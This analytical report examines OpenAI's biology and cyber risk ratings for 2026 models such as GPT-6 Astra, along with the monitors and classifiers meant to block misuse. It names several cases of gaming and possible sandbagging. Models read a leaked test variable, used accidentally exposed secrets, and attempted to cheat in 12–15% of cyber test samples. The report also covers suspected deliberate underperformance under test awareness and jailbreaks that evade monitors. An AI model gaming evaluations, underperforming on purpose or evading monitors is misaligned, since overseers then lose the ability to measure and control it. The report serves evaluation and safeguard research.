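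A score without browsing shows what the model can work out on its own, while a score with browsing is closer to what a user would get. Testers need both, and they need to compare models under the same conditions. SecureBio's 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra didn't do this. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models in the comparison hadn't. Both figures were below the 67.6% scored by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the correction didn't change the order.

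### Astra's High rating

By September 2026, OpenAI was using four tests to judge whether Astra reached High. Three were updated versions of the 2025 troubleshooting tests. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, was designed to avoid contamination. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about errors in each procedure.

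| Test for High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers (108 questions) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice (60 questions) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, short answers (156 questions) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

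The tacit-knowledge threshold is the experts' consensus score. The other three thresholds are roughly the scores of an expert at the 80th percentile. In the virology test, a response earned credit only if it selected every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% under that rule, so those scores can't be compared with the 40% human average in the 2025 card.

OpenAI counted refusals as correct because a model may decline to answer a question it could have answered correctly. This gives a cautious upper estimate. On the tacit knowledge test, it raised Astra's score from the equivalent of 38 correct answers out of 60 to 54, above the threshold of 48.

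A later release narrowed that range. On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra for approved life-science organisations. Infobae reported that it has the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer questions. It scored 78.3% on the Gryphon test, or 85.0% with the remaining refusals counted as correct. This is between 47 and 51 questions out of 60, so the underlying model is very close to the threshold of 48, not well above it as had seemed from Astra's score of 90%.

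OpenAI thinks this test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and it may retire both. Of the two tests that would remain, Astra is far above the threshold on one and clearly below it on the other, ProtocolQA. Its ProtocolQA score of 41.4% is about the same as the median scientist's in 2025. The High rating is still reasonable as a precaution, but "three out of four tests" overstates the evidence.

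### Proxy tests for Critical

The High level was more or less assumed, and the harder question was whether Astra could help an expert create a new biological threat. OpenAI uses proxies for this, which are harmless prediction tasks that require some of the same skills, because asking a model to design a threat and then building it would be irresponsible.

For Astra, OpenAI kept one such test and added three more that used unpublished laboratory data from scientific collaborators. The model couldn't look up the measurements because they weren't public, and OpenAI could check the model's predictions against real experimental results.

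The test it kept concerns adeno-associated virus, which researchers use to carry genes into cells. Altering its protein shell, or capsid, can stop the virus from assembling properly. Dyno Therapeutics, which developed the test, supplied data on 5,000 variants, and the model had to rank another 1,100 by how well they would package. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. A simple baseline using a freely available protein model scores 0.288.

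In the first new test, the model predicted how single changes to a human protein called SHP2 affect the protein's function. The company Velocity Bio had measured 411 such changes. The model saw the results for about half and predicted the rest. The test's score, R², is roughly the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain.

Another test used measurements of how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses allowed entry into cells through receptors from various mammals. Academics had taken these measurements using stand-in viruses that couldn't reproduce. The last test followed viruses that infect bacteria as they evolved for 30 days alongside plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. At each point the model had to predict which mutations would appear next, and the penalty was larger when it had assigned a lower probability to the mutations that did appear.

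| Proxy for Critical | Astra's best reported score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Viral capsid packaging | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 protein function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Virus and plasmid evolution (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The cell-entry and evolution scores come from a helpful-only version, which did slightly better on those tests than the ordinary model.

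Astra missed every threshold, so OpenAI didn't treat it as Critical. The reasoning is that a model that does poorly at these tasks probably can't do the dangerous one, which is harder. Predicting the effect of single changes to a well-studied protein, with half the answers supplied, is much more constrained than inventing something new.

I find that fairly persuasive for biological design, but less so for the Critical threshold as a whole. An expert could get numerical predictions from specialised software and use a general model for other tasks, such as spotting a promising idea or planning the experiments. OpenAI lists creative ideation as a separate bottleneck, and these four tests don't measure it. They also don't test the other route to Critical, in which a model completes the whole production cycle without people.

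The tests also don't seem to track general progress. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on capsid packaging (0.528 and 0.529) and similarly on cell entry, though Astra was far stronger at many other things. Perhaps skill at biological design didn't improve much between the two models, or perhaps the tests depend on a narrow statistical skill that is a poor guide to what else the model could contribute.

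The thresholds also depend on judgement. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts, but only about the three new tests. For capsid packaging, it relied on guidance from internal and outside experts. For the evolution test, it used both expert guidance and a baseline built from mutations seen in other experimental lines. No one has shown that a model becomes dangerous at an R² of 0.60 and is safe at 0.55. Astra's scores on the newer tests, which were far below the thresholds, are therefore more reassuring than its capsid score, which was only just below.

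### Why OpenAI retired two older tests

Before it began testing Astra, OpenAI had been planning to replace two of its earlier Critical proxies. In one, the model received five similar candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model wasn't supposed to be told that. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, both below the 30% threshold.

OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had learned how many binders there were from a variable labeled "single_true" in the test software. A model that knows there is one binder among five can guess right a fifth of the time. The leak evidently didn't help the final Astra, but it could have made a later model look much more capable than it was.

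In the other retired test, Astra designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. OpenAI compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program. Astra won 11.27% of the comparisons, far below the 90% threshold.

The scoring was weak here because OpenAI used other AI models to predict how well each sequence would bind and never checked the binding in a laboratory. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to exploit the predictors' mistakes. In both cases OpenAI based the threshold partly on a survey of 20 experts, but careful thresholds couldn't have fixed either problem.

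### Conflicting results for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and again rated it High in biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi describes a slight decline on the tests for High and a small net gain on the tests for Critical. The outside assessments differ on how much changed.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows no clear overall improvement in biology over earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, while expert virologists scored 21.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was close to it at the top of the rankings, so OpenAI isn't the only company with a model this capable on virology questions. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved modestly on human pathogens but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and World-Class Biology.

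The firm Sequitur Research tested something closer to the second route to Critical, in which the production cycle runs without people. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of the test. The model worked in a simulated laboratory, where it had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results, which would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiment, operated instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted data without further guidance once the run began.

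thezvi reports that Sequitur found large improvements. Yet OpenAI has no indicative threshold for this test, so no score on it would by itself suggest that the model had become Critical. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. This matters less for Critical than for High, because the Critical definition allows for a model connected to laboratory equipment, but few people with bad intentions would have such a place.

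OpenAI also ran two exploratory tests of scientific judgement. In one, which used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimated how likely experiments were to support particular hypotheses. In the other, the model developed new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI graded their accuracy and novelty separately. Both tests are closer to the creative side of research than the four proxies are.

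To test the model's ideas more directly, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version without biological safeguards. They imitated an attacker without specialised knowledge by giving it short, open-ended prompts. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is some evidence against a Critical classification, but the Critical threshold concerns help for an expert, who could steer the model much better than the attacker they imitated.

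thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. OpenAI had observed more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. But awareness of a test doesn't show that a model underperformed on purpose, and the strong result from Sequitur would need a separate explanation if it had. A simpler reading is that the model improved at some biological tasks and not at others. Still, since OpenAI couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming when told to hide it, the low scores can't settle the matter. Even thezvi doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating, though without much confidence. OpenAI has started preparing for a model that does, with four detailed scenarios to guide its safeguards.

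### Test scores and real uplift

A common objection is that these tests overstate the danger. Answering questions about a failed experiment is much easier than carrying out the experiment, and a novice with perfect written advice may still contaminate the samples or misread the result. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some users obtained step-by-step answers about biological hazards that someone with high-school biology could follow, but following such answers takes much less skill than doing the work.

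OpenAI warns that test scores are only a lower bound, which seems to conflict with this objection. I think both can be true, because a score can underestimate what the model can do and still overestimate what a novice can achieve with its help. The High threshold concerns novices, so the objection is quite strong there, especially when the evidence consists of multiple-choice questions. It is weaker for Critical, where the user is an expert who can already do the laboratory work, or where no person does it.

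Agents also affect the level of risk because they can do part of the work themselves. SecureBio tests this by asking an agent to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. A person using such an agent needs less computing skill but still needs the same laboratory skill.

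OpenAI's own protein research gives the best reason to worry that the proxies understate what a model can contribute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes using GPT-6.2 to design small proteins for medical targets. A laboratory made 322 candidates, and 35 of them (about 11%) bound, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). By contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% when it had to find the one binding protein among five. The models and tasks differ, but a researcher who can make hundreds of candidates doesn't need the model to be right every time, and one success in nine may be enough.

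The result has limits. Specialised models proposed the proteins' sequences and helped select the candidates, and the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported higher success rates. Designing a protein that binds to a medical target is also far from creating a biological threat. The general model adds ease of use. OpenAI notes that using and coordinating the specialised programs takes substantial expertise, whereas a researcher can direct GPT-6.2 by changing a written prompt.

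In an earlier project, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had introduced a new mechanism that made a DNA-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments. OpenAI restricted the work to a harmless system. The result shows that a model's suggestions can work in a real laboratory, but not how much a novice would gain from them.

Measuring that gain requires a controlled uplift study. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one the AI and the other only ordinary resources such as internet search, and compare how well they complete the same harmless laboratory tasks. The result therefore reflects both the model's mistakes and its users' misunderstandings. OpenAI lists earlier laboratory uplift studies among its evidence for Astra's High rating. For a threshold about novices, I'd trust a good study of this kind over any of the question sets, provided the participants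 had an agent as capable as the one being sold.

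## Deciding the level of cyber risk

Developers can test a model's ability to hack more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons. They can put real software on an isolated machine, ask the model to break into it and check whether it succeeded. At first, though, most of the evidence for OpenAI's cyber ratings came from puzzles and simulations.

The rating rose from below High to Critical in less than fourteen months.

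| Model | System card | Cyber rating | Key result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Below High | Solved neither simulated network without partial solution code |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | Below High | Not consistent enough |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | High, as a precaution | Passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three main tests |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | High | Solved 11 of 15 simulated networks |
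| GPT-5.5 | Between April and July 2026 | High | Solved 14 of 15 simulated networks, but built no full exploit for real hardened software |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | High | Sol, the strongest, built no full exploit for real hardened software |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Critical | Built working exploits for a real browser and a real operating system |

In its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, OpenAI predicted that models would soon cross the High threshold. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI then extended the High safeguards from a specialised coding model to a general-purpose one. The step to Critical came faster. 29 days after publishing the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, based partly on tests from the previous few days.

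### Puzzles and simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles. The model gets a deliberately vulnerable program or server and must recover a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that it got in. This makes scoring simple, but each puzzle has a planned route to the flag and usually tests one technical skill in isolation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists what the puzzles leave out, including running a long campaign, deceiving people and adapting when a defender responds.

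The puzzles also become too easy. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent tried more than 100 public puzzles, with 12 attempts at each, and did about as well as o3. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI chose 63 puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power, and Sol scored 96.7%. Those puzzles were hard for a model released in February but could barely measure the ability of one released in July, and OpenAI retired them before rating Astra.

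Simulated networks, also called cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a whole operation across several machines. OpenAI used two for ChatGPT agent. One imitated a small online shop with sensitive data in cloud storage, and the other was a simpler exercise with two machines. The agent failed both tests when given only the goal, and again when given a rough plan. It solved both reliably when OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. Evidently, the agent was weak at planning and also couldn't turn a plan it was given into working steps.

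By February 2026 OpenAI had fifteen networks, including versions of both earlier exercises. GPT-5.3-Codex solved twelve, while GPT-5.2-Codex had solved eight. OpenAI counted a network as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the scores reflect a model's best attempt rather than its reliability. The networks also contained less clutter than a network that people use every day, and they had no defenders, who might notice a real attacker's first attempt and prevent further ones.

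The UK government's AI Security Institute ran similar tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol never completed the attack on a second network, which had antivirus software on every machine, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone directed it to attack. That ability is serious but well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

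### The first High rating

OpenAI chose its tests for High by studying past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The puzzles tested the first skill, and the simulated networks tested the second. To test consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code.

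According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough for a High rating. Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, but the evidence that it had become much more consistent was weak. The two models tied on the puzzles and scored 87% and 90% on CVE-Bench, a difference of about one challenge, since OpenAI ran only 34. The clearest improvement was on the simulated networks, where a single success in 16 attempts was enough to pass.

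OpenAI wrote that strong results on all three tests were necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and that it was applying the rating because it couldn't rule the capability out. Some outside evidence went against the rating. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of long, multi-stage operations called CyScenarioBench, and the model solved none of them.

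That evidence soon went out of date. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved 7. If OpenAI had waited for proof before adding the High safeguards, it would have delayed them by a few months at most.

A test score may also mean little until someone has checked how the model got it. In two of the simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that a logging service had exposed by accident and used them to reach the goal. After OpenAI fixed the oversight and reran the tests, the model solved one network in the intended way and failed the other. Later models also looked for shortcuts. The UK institute found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, and GPT-5.5 in 15%.

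### From known flaws to new ones

Exploit benchmarks test whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. For each one, the model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns credit at 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. OpenAI allows five attempts per flaw, and one complete success earns full credit.

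Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the result, because the model's training data may have included information about these old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded by using a different published flaw it recalled, so the attack depended on memory as well as skill. Such recall can also help a real attacker, though mainly against software that nobody has updated.

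To separate skill from memorisation, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. On these, Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than Sol and wrote far less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. These results are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra couldn't have memorised any of the flaws. However, someone else had already found the assigned flaws, and finding them is a large part of an attacker's work.

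ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 869 challenges, guards against the substitution that Astra made by using a separate AI judge that gives credit only if the model exploited the intended flaw. Astra beat Sol on this benchmark too. OpenAI also had to repair SEC-Bench Pro, in which models must find flaws in JavaScript engines without a detailed description of them. The public grading software couldn't trace some attacks to the right cause, which limited the score any model could get.

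Four other tests compared Astra and Sol directly. OpenAI ran the first two and Irregular ran the others.

| Test | What the model must do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
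| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and devices | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long, multi-stage operation at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's system cards with Astra, and it already has almost no room to measure a stronger model. Sandbox Bench is more informative. All but one of the flaws it tests were unknown to the software's makers, so a model couldn't have read about them. The targets resemble the outer layer of the systems OpenAI uses to contain its models. Beating one doesn't mean Astra could escape, because OpenAI puts further barriers behind that layer, but ten successes are a good reason to strengthen the outer layer.

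None of these scores could determine the rating alone. In July, OpenAI had listed ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro as informational and had set no score on them that would indicate High or Critical. The decision about Critical depended much more on attacks against real, well-defended software.

### Attempts on a real browser and operating system

OpenAI first relied on a test called VulnLMP, in which a model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. A separate system checked whether each finding was only a crash or something an attacker could use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but never completed a working exploit. GPT-5.5 mainly struggled to judge which leads deserved more effort and to turn a crash into control of the program. Sol made progress on a flaw where GPT-5.5 had failed, but it didn't complete an exploit either.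 OpenAI used these failures to rule out Critical for both models.

For Astra, OpenAI's experts ran a stricter test of autonomy. They could watch for danger and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools.

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to discover several unknown flaws and combine them into an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release. It succeeded in another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave a local user greater privileges on a hardened configuration.

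These results are the best evidence for the Critical rating because the flaws were new and Astra produced working attacks rather than a high score on a proxy test. The experts had to point it to the right version of the browser, but they didn't correct its method. OpenAI hasn't named the products or described the exploits because some systems may remain unpatched. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how well defended the targets were.

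OpenAI doesn't report how Sol would have done under the same conditions, so a better test setup might explain some of the change from failure in July to success in August. It probably doesn't explain most of the change, since Astra also did far better than Sol on Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber.

### Irregular's result and the word "hardened"

Irregular's findings are harder to reconcile with a Critical rating. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the most difficult category. However, Astra's 86 successes on FrontierCyber included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of the flaws involved let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system.

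Both routes to Critical require success against hardened targets, so Astra wouldn't qualify on Irregular's evidence alone.

Different test conditions may explain part of the conflict. OpenAI gave Astra web access, up to 64 subagents and more than a day to work on the browser, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". The standard release of a modern browser has strong protections, but a careful organisation can add more around it. If Astra can break the standard release but not a browser with these added protections, OpenAI and Irregular would both be right.

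A success should also count for more than a failure here, because one working exploit proves that Astra has the ability under some conditions, while a failed attempt shows only that it didn't succeed under others. OpenAI was therefore right to choose the higher rating. Still, the definition requires "many" hardened systems, and the two impressive examples cover only one browser and one operating system. The claim that Astra meets the definition is an extrapolation from these examples, supported by a larger number of attacks on less protected targets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds the useful condition that Astra can do this "with the right tools and access".

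The evidence that Astra meets the other criterion for Critical, carrying out a complete attack from a high-level goal, is weaker. A browser exploit is only one part of an attack on a bank or a power company. Astra solved nine of the ten operations in CyScenarioBench at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

Astra also showed no progress at avoiding detection. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53%, GPT-5.5 54%, Sol 56% and Astra 52%. Irregular may have changed some of the challenges between these tests, so small differences mean little. But the scores stayed near 50% while the models improved greatly at finding and exploiting flaws. If this holds outside the laboratory, defenders who watch their networks closely would still have a good chance of catching an attack by Astra, even if they couldn't prevent the first break-in.

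### How the harness changes the measurement

Searching for flaws suits a large team of agents because most leads turn up nothing. With 64 subagents, Astra could follow many leads at once and abandon the poor ones. If all 64 had worked throughout the 29-hour first browser run, they would have worked 1,856 hours in total. A test with one agent and a two-hour limit could easily have missed the result.

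Long runs also depend on software that manages the model's memory. OpenAI's coding models use compaction, which condenses earlier work so the model can continue after its context fills up. OpenAI credits compaction with part of GPT-5.2-Codex's improvement on hacking puzzles.

Comparisons between models are unreliable when their harnesses also differ. In February, Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex harness for up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up. It scored 86% on simulated network attacks. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% in Irregular's own harness. It is unclear from these results whether the older model was better at these tasks or had a better harness.

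The same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark. OpenAI reported in July that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%. In September, it reported 34 of 226, or 15%. Conditions other than the number of challenges may also have changed. Astra's score is four times Sol's July score, but in the September figures Astra solved only about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol.

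Web access can contaminate results on public puzzles, as it did in the biology tests, so OpenAI focused on results without browsing when it compared ChatGPT agent with earlier models. It also ran ExploitGym offline to prevent shortcuts and make it harder for a model to escape the test environment. In the expert-led tests, the task was to find unknown flaws in current software, which have no published answers. A real attacker would also have the web, so allowing access made these tests more realistic without making them much easier to cheat.

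The harness also affects who could repeat the attack. OpenAI doesn't give the cost of its browser test. Running dozens of agents for a day may be too expensive for a casual criminal, but a well-funded group could afford much more. The cost is falling. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. A few models from now, a small group may be able to afford an attack that only a large organisation can afford today.

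### Anthropic's Mythos and Google's Gemini

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, without needing a formal cyber level to do so. In *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*, Holguin reports Anthropic's statement that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI was less strict with Astra, which it released widely, with safeguards, despite the model's Critical rating.

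The number of vulnerabilities doesn't show whether Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's Critical threshold, because finding a flaw is different from building a reliable attack on it. In July, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and warned that the advantage this gave defenders might shrink. To compare Mythos Preview with Astra, testers would have to give both models the same targets, tools and time.

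Google rated Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical cyber level. The model reached only the lower alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, according to a part of the model card that ConductAtlas reproduces. Google's critical level is based on expected harm, so a working exploit wouldn't automatically put a model there. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also treats cyber capability purely as a form of misuse, unlike OpenAI's Critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is a poor guide to the newer Gemini 4, because ratings can change in a single generation, as OpenAI's did when it went from High to Critical.

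## Blocking users who seek help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

A developer whose model knows a lot about dangerous biology has to keep that knowledge from a few attackers while serving many students, doctors and scientists. A user who asks an agent to read the literature and work out why an attempt to grow a respiratory virus failed could be developing a vaccine or preparing an attack, and the request alone doesn't show which. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent several layers of safeguards to keep it from giving useful answers to such requests. It has added more since, and Anthropic has built a somewhat different system.

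### What counts as dangerous help

OpenAI started with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm, how they would do it and where an AI model would help them. It worked with outside biosecurity experts to trace how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and listed dozens of techniques for the different phases. It then looked for critical steps. A step was critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay the attacker, several kinds of attacker would need it, and AI could do much of the work.

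Before the launch, OpenAI prepared for misuse by the novices described in its definition of High. It also prepared for misuse by trained scientists, because the experts worried that they might use the model to modify and deploy a known pathogen.

The most important assumption in OpenAI's threat model is that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, because making a weapon takes many steps and each can fail in its own way. One dangerous answer that gets past the safeguards is therefore unlikely to be enough. OpenAI still relied on this assumption for GPT-6 Astra's High safeguards in biology, which use refusals, blocks and bans to slow an attacker down.

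From the threat model, OpenAI derived a taxonomy of biological content:

- Weaponisation covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.
- High-risk dual use covers help that would make it meaningfully easier to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a biological agent that can reproduce. "Dual use" means that the same help serves good and bad ends, and vaccine research often needs it.
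- Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to carry out an experiment.

The question about the failed virus experiment counts as high-risk dual use. OpenAI withholds detailed help of this kind from ordinary users, so it knowingly turns away some vaccine researchers. OpenAI concedes that experts disagree about where the boundaries should be and says its policy errs towards refusing.

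Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify because defenders routinely attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water or power system, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
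| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, investigating an attack | Allow |

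Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evasion, but Anthropic judges that attackers would gain far more from them. For its rule on finding flaws, Anthropic compares Fable 5 with models available now, so the rule permits more as other companies' models improve. By contrast, OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021.

### One request through the layers

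As one layer of protection, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The user with the failed virus experiment should therefore get a general explanation of why such experiments fail, but not a fix for this one.

Training alone didn't make all of the model's answers safe. OpenAI tested it on difficult prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs, and 87.9% of its answers were safe, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI hadn't rated High. On risky prompts chosen to resemble real traffic, 96.9% were safe. Other safeguards had to deal with the unsafe answers.

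A topic classifier, which is a small, fast model, also checks the conversation, but only for whether it is about biology. If it is, the system passes the text to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that determines which part of the taxonomy the text belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. OpenAI can run the classifier on all of the agent's traffic because the reasoning monitor, which takes more compute, checks only a small part of it.

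These monitors scan the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. Checking only the answer could miss a dangerous method the agent found while browsing, or code it wrote to implement one, if it then finished with a harmless summary. The 2025 system still sometimes let users see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning, or in the record of its actions, before the monitor blocked the answer. OpenAI thought this information was unlikely to be detailed enough to be dangerous.

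The last safeguard applies to the user's account. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of misuse, and specialists in biological threats review suspicious accounts. The company can ban the user, try to detect any new account they open and, in extreme cases, tell the police. Although the user keeps any answers they have already read, a ban can prevent them from getting more, which matters if an attacker needs months of help.

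### How often the monitors are right

A monitor's recall is the share of the cases it should flag that it does flag, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A monitor that flagged every message would have perfect recall but very low precision. OpenAI published both numbers for ChatGPT agent.

| Monitor | What it has to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
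| Reasoning monitor | High-risk dual use or weaponisation among biology conversations | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The topic classifier missed 4% of biology conversations. About 26% of the conversations it passed on weren't about biology, but this does little harm because the reasoning monitor then reviews them. The reasoning monitor's mistakes are more serious. It missed about 16% of dangerous examples, and about 35% of its alarms were false, any of which could block a legitimate answer. OpenAI accepted lower precision to get high recall because it considered missing an attack much worse than frustrating a legitimate user.

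The reasoning monitor judges only text that the topic classifier has flagged, so multiplying their recalls gives an estimate that together they catch about 80% of dangerous content (0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80). This estimate is only illustrative, because OpenAI measured the two recalls on different material. It tested the topic classifier on text representing ordinary traffic, and the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had worked against an earlier version. The true share may be much higher for clumsy requests and much lower for requests from someone who has learned to disguise biology as something else.

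Multiplication is also valid only if the errors are independent. If the same disguise gets a request past both monitors, or past the model and the monitors, the layers add less protection than their separate scores suggest.

The precision figures are even easier to misread, because precision depends on how common dangerous requests are. Imagine 100,000 requests, of which one is harmful, and a monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 1,000 harmless requests. Even if it always catches the harmful one, only 1 alarm in about 1,001 is correct, a precision of 0.1%. In general:

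precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 0.00001 in this example. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. The reasoning monitor's precision of 0.647 came from a test set full of difficult and dangerous examples, so the share of correct alarms in everyday use is probably much lower.

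This is why banning people after a single alarm would be a mistake. Repeated alarms are better evidence. If a monitor caught each dangerous request with a probability of 0.8, and its errors were independent, the chance that it would miss ten in a row would be 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. The errors are not independent when an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, because a trick that works once will probably work ten times. OpenAI therefore made preventing universal jailbreaks the main focus of its work on these safeguards.

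### Reading activations and restricting suspicious accounts

With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. When a classifier detects a pattern suggesting that the model is about to write something harmful, OpenAI pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. This makes the user less likely to see part of a dangerous answer before it is blocked.

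Activations could also help detect disguised requests. A coded question may contain no suspicious words, but the model still has to decode it to answer usefully. An attacker might also find wording that changes the activations enough to avoid detection. OpenAI also has to retrain these classifiers for every model because the activation patterns differ.

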